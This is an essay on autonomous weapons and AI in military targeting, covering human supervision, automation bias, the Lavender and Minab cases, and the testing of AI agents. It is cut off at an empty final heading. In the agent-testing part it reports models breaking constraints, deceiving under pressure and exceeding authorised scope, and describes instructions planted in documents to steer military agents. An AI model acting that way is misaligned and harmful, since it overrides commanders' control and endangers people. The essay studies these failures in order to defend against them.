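One objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine does not understand what a life is. The same is true of an artillery shell, but the gunners' understanding seems to be enough. The officer who launches an autonomous drone also understands what a life is, so anyone making this objection has to explain why her understanding counts for less.

The usual distinction between a heat-seeking missile and an autonomous drone is who selects the target. A pilot fires the missile at an aircraft he has selected, and the missile only follows it, whereas someone who deploys an autonomous drone leaves it to select the target. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) accepts that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings. But according to Skerker and colleagues, he also argues that a just attack requires a relationship between attacker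 and target, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the target legitimate. He thinks a machine's choice of target breaks that relationship.

Artillery makes the distinction less clear. A gunner who shells a wood may not know how many people are in it, let alone who they are. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, therefore calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. That goes a little too far, because the gunner has chosen the place and time of the attack, while a commander who gives a drone six hours to search a district leaves much more of that choice to the drone. But this is a difference of degree, and a drone given ten minutes to search a small area would be close to artillery.

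A soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine knows even less about its victim than the gunner does. Sparrow condemns these mines too, so his position is consistent. Anti-vehicle mines are harder for him, because they kill crews whom nobody selected, yet many states keep them while banning anti-personnel mines. Drones that hunt tanks, which the Red Cross would restrict but not ban, raise the same problem. If a machine's choice violates the dignity of the people it kills, it is hard to see why it should matter that they are inside a tank.

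Skerker and colleagues try to mark the difference another way, by treating war as a reciprocal arrangement between soldiers. Soldiers normally have a right not to be killed, but by taking on the role they give up part of that right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and those enemies do the same for them. Only someone who can have moral duties and understand the gravity of killing can receive this permission to kill. A machine cannot receive it, because it has no fear of death and no life of its own to value. An officer cannot pass her permission on to a machine either, just as an accountant who may see a client's papers may not send them to another firm. On their view, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs even a soldier she could lawfully have shot herself.

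Skerker and colleagues also consider the objection that a weapon too simple to follow the law of war is merely a tool, so the officer does the killing, while one sophisticated enough to follow it may be a moral agent that can receive the permission. They accept the first claim but reject the second, because a machine might follow the rules better than people do, by seeing more and reacting faster, without understanding why the rules matter.

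This answer oddly implies that a crude drone that attacks any warm body would escape the objection because it is a mere tool, while a careful drone that spared anyone who surrendered would wrong every soldier it killed. Skerker and colleagues could still condemn the crude drone as indiscriminate. But a soldier in a trench would surely rather face the careful one, so it is hard to believe that it shows him less respect. The account also starts with volunteers and leaves conscripts to a more complex argument. Skerker and colleagues do not claim that their objection always outweighs the lives a weapon might save.

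The dignity objection thus applies to a loitering drone that hunts fighters in a city and, if applied consistently, probably to one that hunts crewed tanks. It does not apply to a ship's gun that fires at missiles, or to maintenance software. Recognizing targets more accurately would not meet the objection. To meet it, an army could have a person choose each target, which would change the weapon concept, or limit the weapon to targets with nobody inside. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* is less strict and leaves open whether some autonomous weapons could meet a basic standard of respect under the right conditions.

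The argument does not formally cover decision-support systems, because a person makes the decision. But the complaint about data points applies to any software that ranks people as targets, and to some lists that analysts compile by hand. Asaro also requires the human decision to be considered and informed, which rules out an officer who approves names without reading the evidence. An army cannot avoid his objection by dividing a weapon into parts. If a computer receives pictures from one drone and orders a missile strike from somewhere else without human involvement, he counts the whole network as an autonomous weapon.

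### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments about moral judgement. The first, as set out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), is that computers cannot exercise moral judgement because it cannot be reduced to a list of rules, and computers can only follow such lists. The blog replies that machine learning could let software infer moral principles from sample cases. This does not prove that software can learn moral judgement, but it makes it doubtful that computers can only follow lists of rules.

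Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a machine cannot have the right intention, because acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. Many people would think something was wrong with what a soldier did if he joined the army because he hated an ethnic group and wanted to kill its members, even if he only ever shot lawful targets. Christian writers on just war, from Augustine onwards, also cared about both a soldier's intentions and his actions. A machine that killed only lawful targets would therefore still lack something that a good soldier has.

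The main objection is that preferring soldiers for their better motives may lead to more attacks on the wrong people. The blog imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misses things, and a machine with no moral reasons that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 15 more attacks on the wrong targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept much of this, and treat the lack of right reasons as a serious objection that other considerations can outweigh. They accept that the objection applies to a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary mine, since only the first chooses whom to kill, even though the first might still be the better weapon.

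Skerker and colleagues add that the argument can also favor machines, because a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act from hatred or revenge either. If most soldiers killed for bad reasons, replacing them with machines would be an improvement. To avoid depending on how soldiers actually behave, they base their argument on the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the soldier uses it. But the hateful soldier may well have this capacity, so the intuition that he acts wrongly no longer supports the case against machines.

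The right-reasons argument applies to much the same weapons as the dignity argument, since both concern machines that choose whom to kill. Designers could fully answer it only by building a machine with real beliefs and desires, and an army would then have to justify sending that machine into battle. For decision-support software, a more modest change could be enough. An officer who sees only a score of 0.94 may have a reason to trust the software but no reason of her own to think that a particular man is a lawful target. If the software also shows her the intercepted call and the video of him loading a rocket launcher, and she has time to examine them, she can judge for herself.

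## Human supervision as a safeguard

An officer who has time to examine the evidence behind a proposed strike can judge the target for herself, and defence ministries rely heavily on such officers. JSP 936 lets a team count an officer's check when it rates a system's remaining risk, and the Ministry of Defence expects that teams could ultimately bring almost any concept under meaningful human control. Requiring an officer to approve each attack by the loitering drone over the city creates a new concept, which is safer than the old one only if she would notice when the software had chosen a wrong target and could stop the attack in time.

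### What makes control meaningful

Campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" of weapons for years without agreeing on what the term meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for it. The paper begins by noting that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for example if her only task is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

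Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. For example, a system tracks a commander's wish not to kill children if, in a wide range of circumstances, it would detect children at the target and hold back, and would not report children who weren't there. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted its pictures correctly by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, and a supervisor who saw only the label could not have corrected the mistake.

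The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. She need not be present when those effects occur. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink before driving.

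The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a drone's programmers know that it performs badly in snow but assume that this is the commander's problem, while the commander accepts responsibility but believes the drone works in any weather. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the responsibility, which leaves a responsibility gap.

A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that she controls it and is guilty. They also leave others to decide how reliably a system must respond, so two ministries could accept the theory and disagree about whether software that misses one child in 100 is good enough. But the theory is more useful than counting the people in the loop, because an assessor who applies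 it examines what those people know and whether that knowledge could change the outcome.

### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

If an operator has to approve each attack, a drone does not attack until it receives her approval, so a lost radio message prevents the attack. If she supervises it with a veto, the drone attacks unless she stops it, and a lost message lets the attack go ahead. When the army relies on limits set before launch, nobody intervenes afterwards, and people control the drone only through their choice of place, time and targets.

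Suppose one supervisor can veto attacks by 12 drones. Each drone announces an attack every six minutes on average, then waits ten seconds before carrying it out, so she receives two announcements a minute. If they arrive at random, about 28% will be followed by another within ten seconds, while she may still be examining the first. The second drone may then attack before she has looked at its picture, whereas a rule requiring her approval would make it wait.

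Asaro believes a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast his view with that of Mark Roorda, who argues that commanders can keep control without approving each attack if they follow targeting procedures such as NATO's. Roorda says those procedures would restrict the weapon to places where it does what the commander intends, and that a commander who ignored them would clearly be to blame.

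Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says a general would need to know before launch whether the weapon could operate lawfully in that location, whether civilians might be there, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators were trained. Her signature on an order would not show that she had been able to assess all this.

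Limits set beforehand work best in surroundings that present few difficult choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving driverless cars their own lanes so that they never have to deal with cyclists. The open sea similarly simplifies targeting for a ship's gun, since few things there fly like a missile. A crew that has set the gun's limits well may have good control over it even though nobody can consider each shot. An inhabited street offers no such separation, because fighters and civilians share it.

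### Meaningful human command

Some military researchers think that demands for human control require people to intervene too much. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that close supervision needs radio links that an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person loses the speed that armies want from autonomous systems. They would instead apply "mission command", in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to accept, and lets them decide how. A machine would act on its own within the commander's intent.

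Their fictional example is an uncrewed vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes with different risks, and the commander chooses the one that is partly hidden by trees. He orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway round.

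Most people would want a human driver to do the same, and Hepworth and colleagues count the vehicle's behaviour as a success. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it. A loitering drone that reasoned this way could treat a lost link as grounds for attacking outside its boundary, because the attack served the commander's wider purpose. For weapons, engineers would have to enforce the most important limits separately, for instance with a run-time monitor, so that no interpretation of the commander's intent could relax them.

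Mission command also depends on trust between people. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not apply to machines, although a commander can gain confidence in a machine by watching it perform. A lieutenant who exceeds his orders can be asked to justify himself, and he knows this when he decides to exceed them.

The two approaches have much in common. Hepworth and colleagues list four things that existing accounts of meaningful human control usually require: trained operators with clear information, a real chance to intervene, a reliable and predictable system, and accountability throughout the system's life. Their own proposal drops only the expectation that a person can intervene while the machine is acting. Dropping it may be acceptable for an ambulance, where a wrong turn causes a delay of minutes, but it is much harder to accept for a weapon that attacks people.

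### Twenty seconds per target

Even a rule that a person must approve every attack can provide very little protection. Suppose software proposes 1,440 targets during an eight-hour shift, and one officer reviews them all. Even if he takes no breaks, he has only 20 seconds for each. If one proposal in ten is wrong, 144 of them are people or buildings that the army should not attack.

In 20 seconds the officer can read the entry, glance at a picture and see the software's confidence score. All three come from the same data that caused the software's errors. Suppose he catches one in ten of the wrong proposals and mistakenly rejects one in 50 of the right ones. He then approves about 1,400 targets, about 130 of them wrong. The army can truthfully report that a human approved every strike, but his review reduces the error rate only from 10% to 9.3%.

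Suppose the officer instead has three minutes for each target and can consult something the software did not use, such as a new satellite image. He will review 160 targets in a shift, 16 of them wrong. If he catches eight in ten of the wrong ones, he will approve about three. Under the old method he would have approved about 14 of the 16, so much of the drop to three comes from his better evidence. The army would need nine officers to check all 1,440 targets this way in one shift, and they would approve about 29 wrong ones instead of 130.

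Extra time alone would help much less, because an officer who studies the same out-of-date picture for three minutes will probably reach the same conclusion he reached in 20 seconds. Training also matters, since an officer who knows that the software confuses pipes with rifles will know what to check.

Better software might even make the officer less careful. If only one proposal in 100 were wrong, he would see about 14 wrong ones in a shift, among more than 1,400 correct ones. After hours of correct proposals, he would have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The total number of mistakes would still fall, but he would probably do less to prevent them.

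### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It may have contributed to two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews' reliance on the machine was therefore partly an organisational habit, and warning individual operators might not have changed it.

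Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft and had to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

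People who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after advice from the algorithm. The figure was 25% among people with some knowledge and experience, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people who learn more come to understand its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make officers more likely to accept bad advice. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways.

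These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they show how much people relied on the AI but not how often it led them into mistakes. People had good reason to take advice, because in five practice rounds without a time limit they identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft correctly, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

The participants were also members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that they are a fair substitute for soldiers because relatively junior personnel would do this kind of task. But a soldier who has used one system for months knows how it tends to behave, and may have become more suspicious of it or more used to agreeing with it.

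According to Hepworth and colleagues, a more recent experiment by Lushenko and Sparrow found in 2024 that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed machines than in teams where machines directed people. This is evidence of what future officers prefer, but not of whether they would catch a machine's mistakes.

### Lavender

The best-known claim about rushed supervision concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army relied heavily on target lists produced with AI, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Personnel reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. The Cove summarises the reporting and the army's reply.

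The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The army said its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and it called the published figures "baseless in fact". The time spent on each target, the error rate and the number of targets remain in dispute.

If the officers' account is right, Lavender's reviewers were in much the same position as the officer with 1,440 targets. In the army's account, analysts assessed the targets themselves and used the database only to help them find information. An outsider could not tell from the names of the two systems which account is true. To settle the question, an independent investigator would need the approval logs, the evidence shown to each reviewer and a sample of targets to check.

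### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the United States had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released the results and said the investigation was continuing, so public evidence about the causes comes mainly from unnamed officials.

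The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* sets out the account officials gave to Bloomberg. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground years before the strike. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards base.

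Officials also said the people who checked targets were under pressure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The military had also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

The same officials said AI contributed to the failure. Some personnel at US Central Command relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Hindustan Times also reports that there is no evidence the company's software was at fault.

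The reporting does not establish that AI chose the school as a target by itself. The New Indian Express cites an earlier Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the campaign, but the Post's report describes the operation in general. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the strike. Their claim is compatible with the later account, in which people relied on the software for a check it was not meant to do.

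A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in the Minab strike and in a second strike in Lamerd. The mission's report is not binding.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow, because AI could have made things worse without creating the faulty intelligence, by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise their judgement. The officials' account fits this view, since some staff apparently expected the software to catch the inconsistency. But an old database entry could also have misled officers working on paper, and until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say how much difference the software made.

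The officials' account shows why adding another reviewer may not help. Semafor reports that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. More officers reading the same database entry would also have seen a military base. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the process failed to track the school, because the record used for targeting did not reflect the change to the site.

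### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The United States revised its doctrine for choosing targets only weeks after announcing the Minab investigation. The military has not published the text, but NDTV carries Bloomberg's account of it. The doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Human approval would be replaced by something closer to a veto, so an attack would no longer be delayed if an officer was too distracted or overloaded to respond.

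The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI and urges caution about using its output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the enhanced material on reducing civilian harm as one of the main updates.

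These warnings are hard to reconcile with the doctrine's expectation that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and process intelligence far faster than people can. An officer who monitors such a system cannot repeat its analysis. She can check a sample or look for obvious warning signs, but the safety of the attacks she does not fully check then depends on the software and the limits placed on it.

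The Pentagon told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision, but it did not specify a minimum time for a decision or what evidence a commander must see. Central Command gave a similar assurance about the Iran campaign, but officials reported over-reliance on Maven in that campaign.

### Better supervision

An army could make officers wait before approving a strike. The delay helps when they have something useful to do in that time, such as asking a patrol to look at the target building. It is no use on a ship facing a missile, and an officer with no new evidence may just wait until the delay ends.

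Independent evidence is more valuable, and software can supply some of it. Targeting experts cited by NDTV suggest an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag a possible school for human review. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools that search the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target. Fatigue does not affect such checks, but they need sources that differ from those behind the original proposal, and officers might again assume that a target without a flag is safe.

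Telling people how uncertain the software is may have little effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, some people read that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing and training, while others read that it was still being tested and trained. Those who read the first description changed their answers only about 1.7 percentage points more often. A display that explained what was uncertain about a particular target, for example that its photograph was six years old, might work better than a general warning, but the experiment did not test one.

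The same experiment gives some idea of the effects of workload and skill. People who had advice from the algorithm changed their answers about 3.5 points more often in the harder rounds, and about one point less often for each additional aircraft they had identified correctly in practice. These effects are modest, and the experiment did not measure how many wrong targets a military reviewer would catch.

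The Cove's proposals for Australian commanders include a warning flag for recommendations based on doubtful data and a short list of questions for the legal officer. The most useful question is whether the target is lawful based on evidence the unit holds independently of the AI. If the answer is no, the commander knows that approving the strike would not be an independent check on the software. The flag is weaker because it changes the paperwork and the later review but does not stop the strike. The article presents its proposals as drafts for units to try and reports no results.

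Workload limits are the easiest remedy to calculate but probably the least welcome, because commanders would have to hire more reviewers or accept fewer strikes. The officer with three minutes per target could approve at most 160 targets a shift, a ninth of the number the software proposes.

An army can test whether the officers who review its software's output are an effective safeguard. During exercises, it could add 100 old cases with known errors to the officers' normal queue, without marking them, and count how many they catch. If they catch 80, the army has some basis for counting their review when it rates the remaining risk. If they catch 10, it should assess the system almost as if the software were acting alone.

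## Language models and AI agents in military decisions

An army can test whether a reviewer catches wrong targets by hiding old cases with known errors in the reviewer's queue. This test is much harder to set up for a language model that plans how to move a brigade across a river, because several plans might work and experienced officers may disagree about which would fail.

The Pentagon is buying such models anyway. BISI's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI won contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of the company's model, Claude.

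### A product made for other purposes

Safety by design assumes that engineers know what a system is for. The makers of the vehicle drone could state its operational design domain as open farmland in daylight, then test it there. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, because its developer trained it to attempt almost any task that can be described in words. A staff officer might ask the same model to summarise a supply report and to suggest which bridge to destroy. Good summaries are very weak evidence that the model will choose targets well.

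A ministry that buys a commercial model can do little to follow the British rules on training data. The developer collected more text than anyone could read, and the ministry usually cannot inspect all of it. If that text included a classic staff-college exercise and its solution, the model may do well on the exercise for that reason.

The ministry also did not build the model, so it depends on the supplier to explain how it works, and the supplier may not be able to. Richard and colleagues point out that developers cannot interpret the internal workings of their most advanced models, so they mostly give the models selected inputs and observe what happens.

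Updates shorten the time available for testing. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 required suppliers' models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, according to BISI. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge whether a plan is sound, she would need 75 hours to check 300 plans. If none failed, that would be enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100. Supporting a claim of less than one in 10,000 would require checking 30,000 plans, which would take about 31 experts working eight hours a day for all 30 days. Testing a modest claim about one task is therefore feasible, but the army would have to repeat the work for each new task and each new version of the model.

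### What agents do to a test

Richard and colleagues' August 2026 paper on AI agents in command and control is the most detailed public treatment of this problem. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and they argue that agents weaken all of them.

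The paper's conclusions come from a dozen interviews and from comparing the documents with the known properties of agents. The paper contains no new trials of agents, so it cannot show how often a military agent fails. It is good evidence that published methods leave gaps, though classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

One gap is in test coverage. Testers cannot try every case, so they group similar cases and try one from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes new tasks for army units. It might move a maintenance unit from one support area to another or, an hour before the main attack begins, take away the unit that screens it. A tester could easily put both in a group called "unit reassignments", test only the first and learn nothing about the second.

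Errors an agent makes during a task can also be missing from its final answer. For example, it might produce a sensible plan after using a tool without permission. Testers therefore have to judge its whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of sources it consulted, tools it used and tasks it delegated. The number of possible trajectories grows very quickly with the length of the task.

Agents also choose some of their own inputs. In another of the paper's examples, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships and decides which sensors to query. If it queries different sensors in fog than in clear weather, a tester cannot easily tell whether the fog or the choice of sensors changed the result. An enemy could exploit this freedom by planting an instruction in a document that the agent is likely to read. A language model receives both its orders and its evidence as text, so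 it may follow the planted instruction. Checking that the document has the right format would not reveal the instruction.

The same naval agent carries its memory from one watch to the next without marking which entries are observations and which are its own inferences. A contact recorded as "probably a fishing boat" on Monday could be recorded as "a fishing boat" by Wednesday. The agent now behaves differently than it did when the navy tested it, but nobody has changed its software, so the usual rules would not require a new test.

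A commander may also be unable to tell whether an agent changed its priorities as a sensible response to new intelligence or because it misinterpreted her intent. Richard and colleagues cite benchmark tests by Li and colleagues (2026) in which many leading models broke their constraints or behaved deceptively under pressure to get a result, and newer models were not reliably safer. Developers reported in 2026 that some of their own agents had exceeded their authorised scope.

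Testing each agent separately does not show how a group of them will behave. In the planning example, three subordinate agents might return sound plans for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, but each plan might assume a different location for the brigade. Human staff would probably notice this while talking to one another, but the planning agent replaces those conversations. Measuring the group's performance is also difficult. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), whom Richard and colleagues also cite, found that seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

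### Ten steps at 98%

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to produce a plan, and each step depends on the one before. It gets each step right 98% of the time, its failures are independent, and nothing corrects them. The chance that all ten steps are right is

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

If an AI agent had a 98% chance of getting each step of a plan right, and mistakes at different steps were independent, almost one in five ten-step plans would contain at least one mistake. Only about 36% of 50-step plans would be free of mistakes. To get all ten steps right 98% of the time, the agent would need to be right about 99.8% of the time at each step. The 98% figure is illustrative, since Richard and colleagues give no success rate for any military agent.

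Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because an agent's output at one step becomes its input at the next. If a single garbled report misleads several steps, the mistakes are concentrated in fewer plans. If the agent still gets each step right 98% of the time overall, the share of plans without mistakes could be anywhere from 80%, if no two mistakes occur in the same plan, to 98%, if they always occur together. In the 98% case, the flawed plans would be worse, because every step in them would be wrong.

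Checks between steps can change the result much more. If a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten and the agent corrects them, only 0.2% of steps remain wrong, and about 98% of plans contain no mistakes. If the check catches only half the mistakes, about 90% of plans contain none. The simple calculation therefore applies only when mistakes go uncorrected between steps.

A check's ability to catch mistakes depends on what it compares the answer with. Richard and colleagues discuss a proposed design in which separate validation agents inspect each message before it goes to the next agent. These agents can find missing or impossible values but not a plausible value that is wrong. If an agent reports that a bridge can carry 7,000 tonnes, a simple limit on permitted values would stop the message. If it reports 70 tonnes for a bridge that can carry only 40, the message looks normal,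 and every later step will route tanks across it. An engineer's survey of the bridge would expose the mistake, but a second copy of the same model might well repeat it.

A check also has to come before any irreversible step. For example, checking a bridge's weight limit can protect the crew of the first tank only if it happens before they cross.

### How testers might recover some confidence

Richard and colleagues think that testers cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent plans safely", but could support narrower claims if the necessary methods mature.

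The first step is to define the conditions in which the agent is meant to operate (its operational design domain), as makers of self-driving cars do, and to sample test scenarios from them. This works less well for an agent in a military headquarters than for a car, because an enemy is trying to create situations outside those conditions.

For the most dangerous actions, engineers can put a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker could, for example, block any order to move the screening unit unless the commander has approved it. This resembles run-time assurance for aircraft and has the same weakness, which is that engineers have to write the rule precisely. "Do not move this unit without approval" is precise enough, but "do not leave the attack exposed" is too vague.

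Testers also have to judge the thousands of trajectories that their tests produce. They can use another language model for this, but Lù and colleagues (2025) found none that judged agents well across all types of task. When Khalifa and colleagues (2026) changed agents' written reasoning but left their actions the same, the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would therefore use such judges to sort cases for closer attention, not to certify a system.

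The navy could detect changes caused by memory by keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly giving both versions a sample of the same live inputs. If their answers diverge, something in the working agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour. Correcting the error can be slow, because other agents may already have received a false report and acted on it. Testers could find out how far such errors spread by planting known faults in the messages between agents and seeing which faults the other agents catch.

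Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person answerable for any remaining uncertainty. Many of the methods they describe come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. They also barely assess human supervision, so their work does not show that an officer could catch what these methods miss.

### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, thinks the problem is more fundamental than immature methods. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, start from risk thresholds, the levels of risk a society is willing to bear. Analysts first worked out such thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and safety-critical and defence systems must still meet them. Khlaaf and West argue that foundation models (general-purpose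 models) must meet them too. They warn that governments are heading for a race to the bottom, which would harm American security as well as civilians.

The argument is that a system whose failure can kill people needs evidence that it meets an accepted threshold, and that commercial models lack it. AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports Khlaaf's view that the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems. She added that proper testing takes much longer than the four contracts allowed, and that the Pentagon had cut its operational test office in half.

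Her judgement about those models may already be out of date, because the companies have since released much better ones. But ministries still need evidence about the new models. Even if a new version failed half as often as the old one, a ministry that knew neither failure rate could not tell whether the new one met the threshold.

Khlaaf sometimes claims more than this. In a 2026 statement, she wrote that generative AI invents outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the task, since a model could be right half the time about one question and almost always right about another. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) quotes her as questioning whether these models can succeed "in any military settings at all". This seems too broad for a tool that helps staff find a paragraph in a policy document, since they can read the original. Her doubt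 is much more persuasive for targeting, where a mistake can kill people before anyone finds it.

### Narrow tasks with independent checks

The best reply to Khlaaf is that an army can confine a model to one task and check the results by other means, so it does not have to trust the whole model. Suppose a model reads 200 supply messages and fills in a table of each unit's fuel. An ordinary program compares the totals with the depot's records, and a clerk looks into any difference. The army can tolerate quite a few of the model's mistakes, because the program and the clerk will find most of them before a convoy leaves.

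This works because the depot's records don't come from the model and comparing totals takes less time than reading 200 messages. Suppose the army instead asks the model which of six buildings is an enemy headquarters. No program can look up the answer, and an analyst who checks it properly has to redo most of the original work. If she skips that work, she may just accept the model's answer. Defense One (2026) describes research in which users relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

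It is also hard to keep a model limited to a narrow use. Armies buy general-purpose models partly because one product can do many jobs, and a clerk whose model handles fuel well will be tempted to ask it about ambush risks. Engineers can prevent this by replacing the open text box with a form that accepts only supply messages. Official rules may not cover this change in use. The US directive, for example, is about autonomous weapons, and Tan points out that it is unclear how it would classify agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps.

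The reply therefore resolves Khlaaf's criticism for tasks with an independent check, but her criticism still applies to open-ended advice about whom to attack. The reply also does little to address the risk of using a model for advice in a crisis between nuclear powers, where a recommendation to escalate could be dangerous even if every fact in the answer is correct.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow one use of its own model on grounds of reliability. Hegseth had told his department in January to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, he met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous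 warfare, but says it had agreed to drop all the others, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports.

Amodei objects to supplying fully autonomous weapons mainly because of the limits of present models. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the department to improve their reliability and says that it did not accept. He also argued that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". On his account, better models with proper guardrails could make such weapons acceptable, and he did not argue that a machine should never decide to kill.

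He objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle and called it incompatible with democratic values. More capable AI would make such surveillance worse, because the AI could assemble scattered records of a person's movements and web browsing into a picture of their whole life.

Anthropic's limit on weapons does not cover decision support, so Claude could still help plan an attack that a person then approved. Khlaaf thinks the attention to company "red lines" distracts from how inaccurate such models are in targeting. She has a point, because an officer's approval is a real check on the model only if the officer has time and independent evidence.

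### The Pentagon's position

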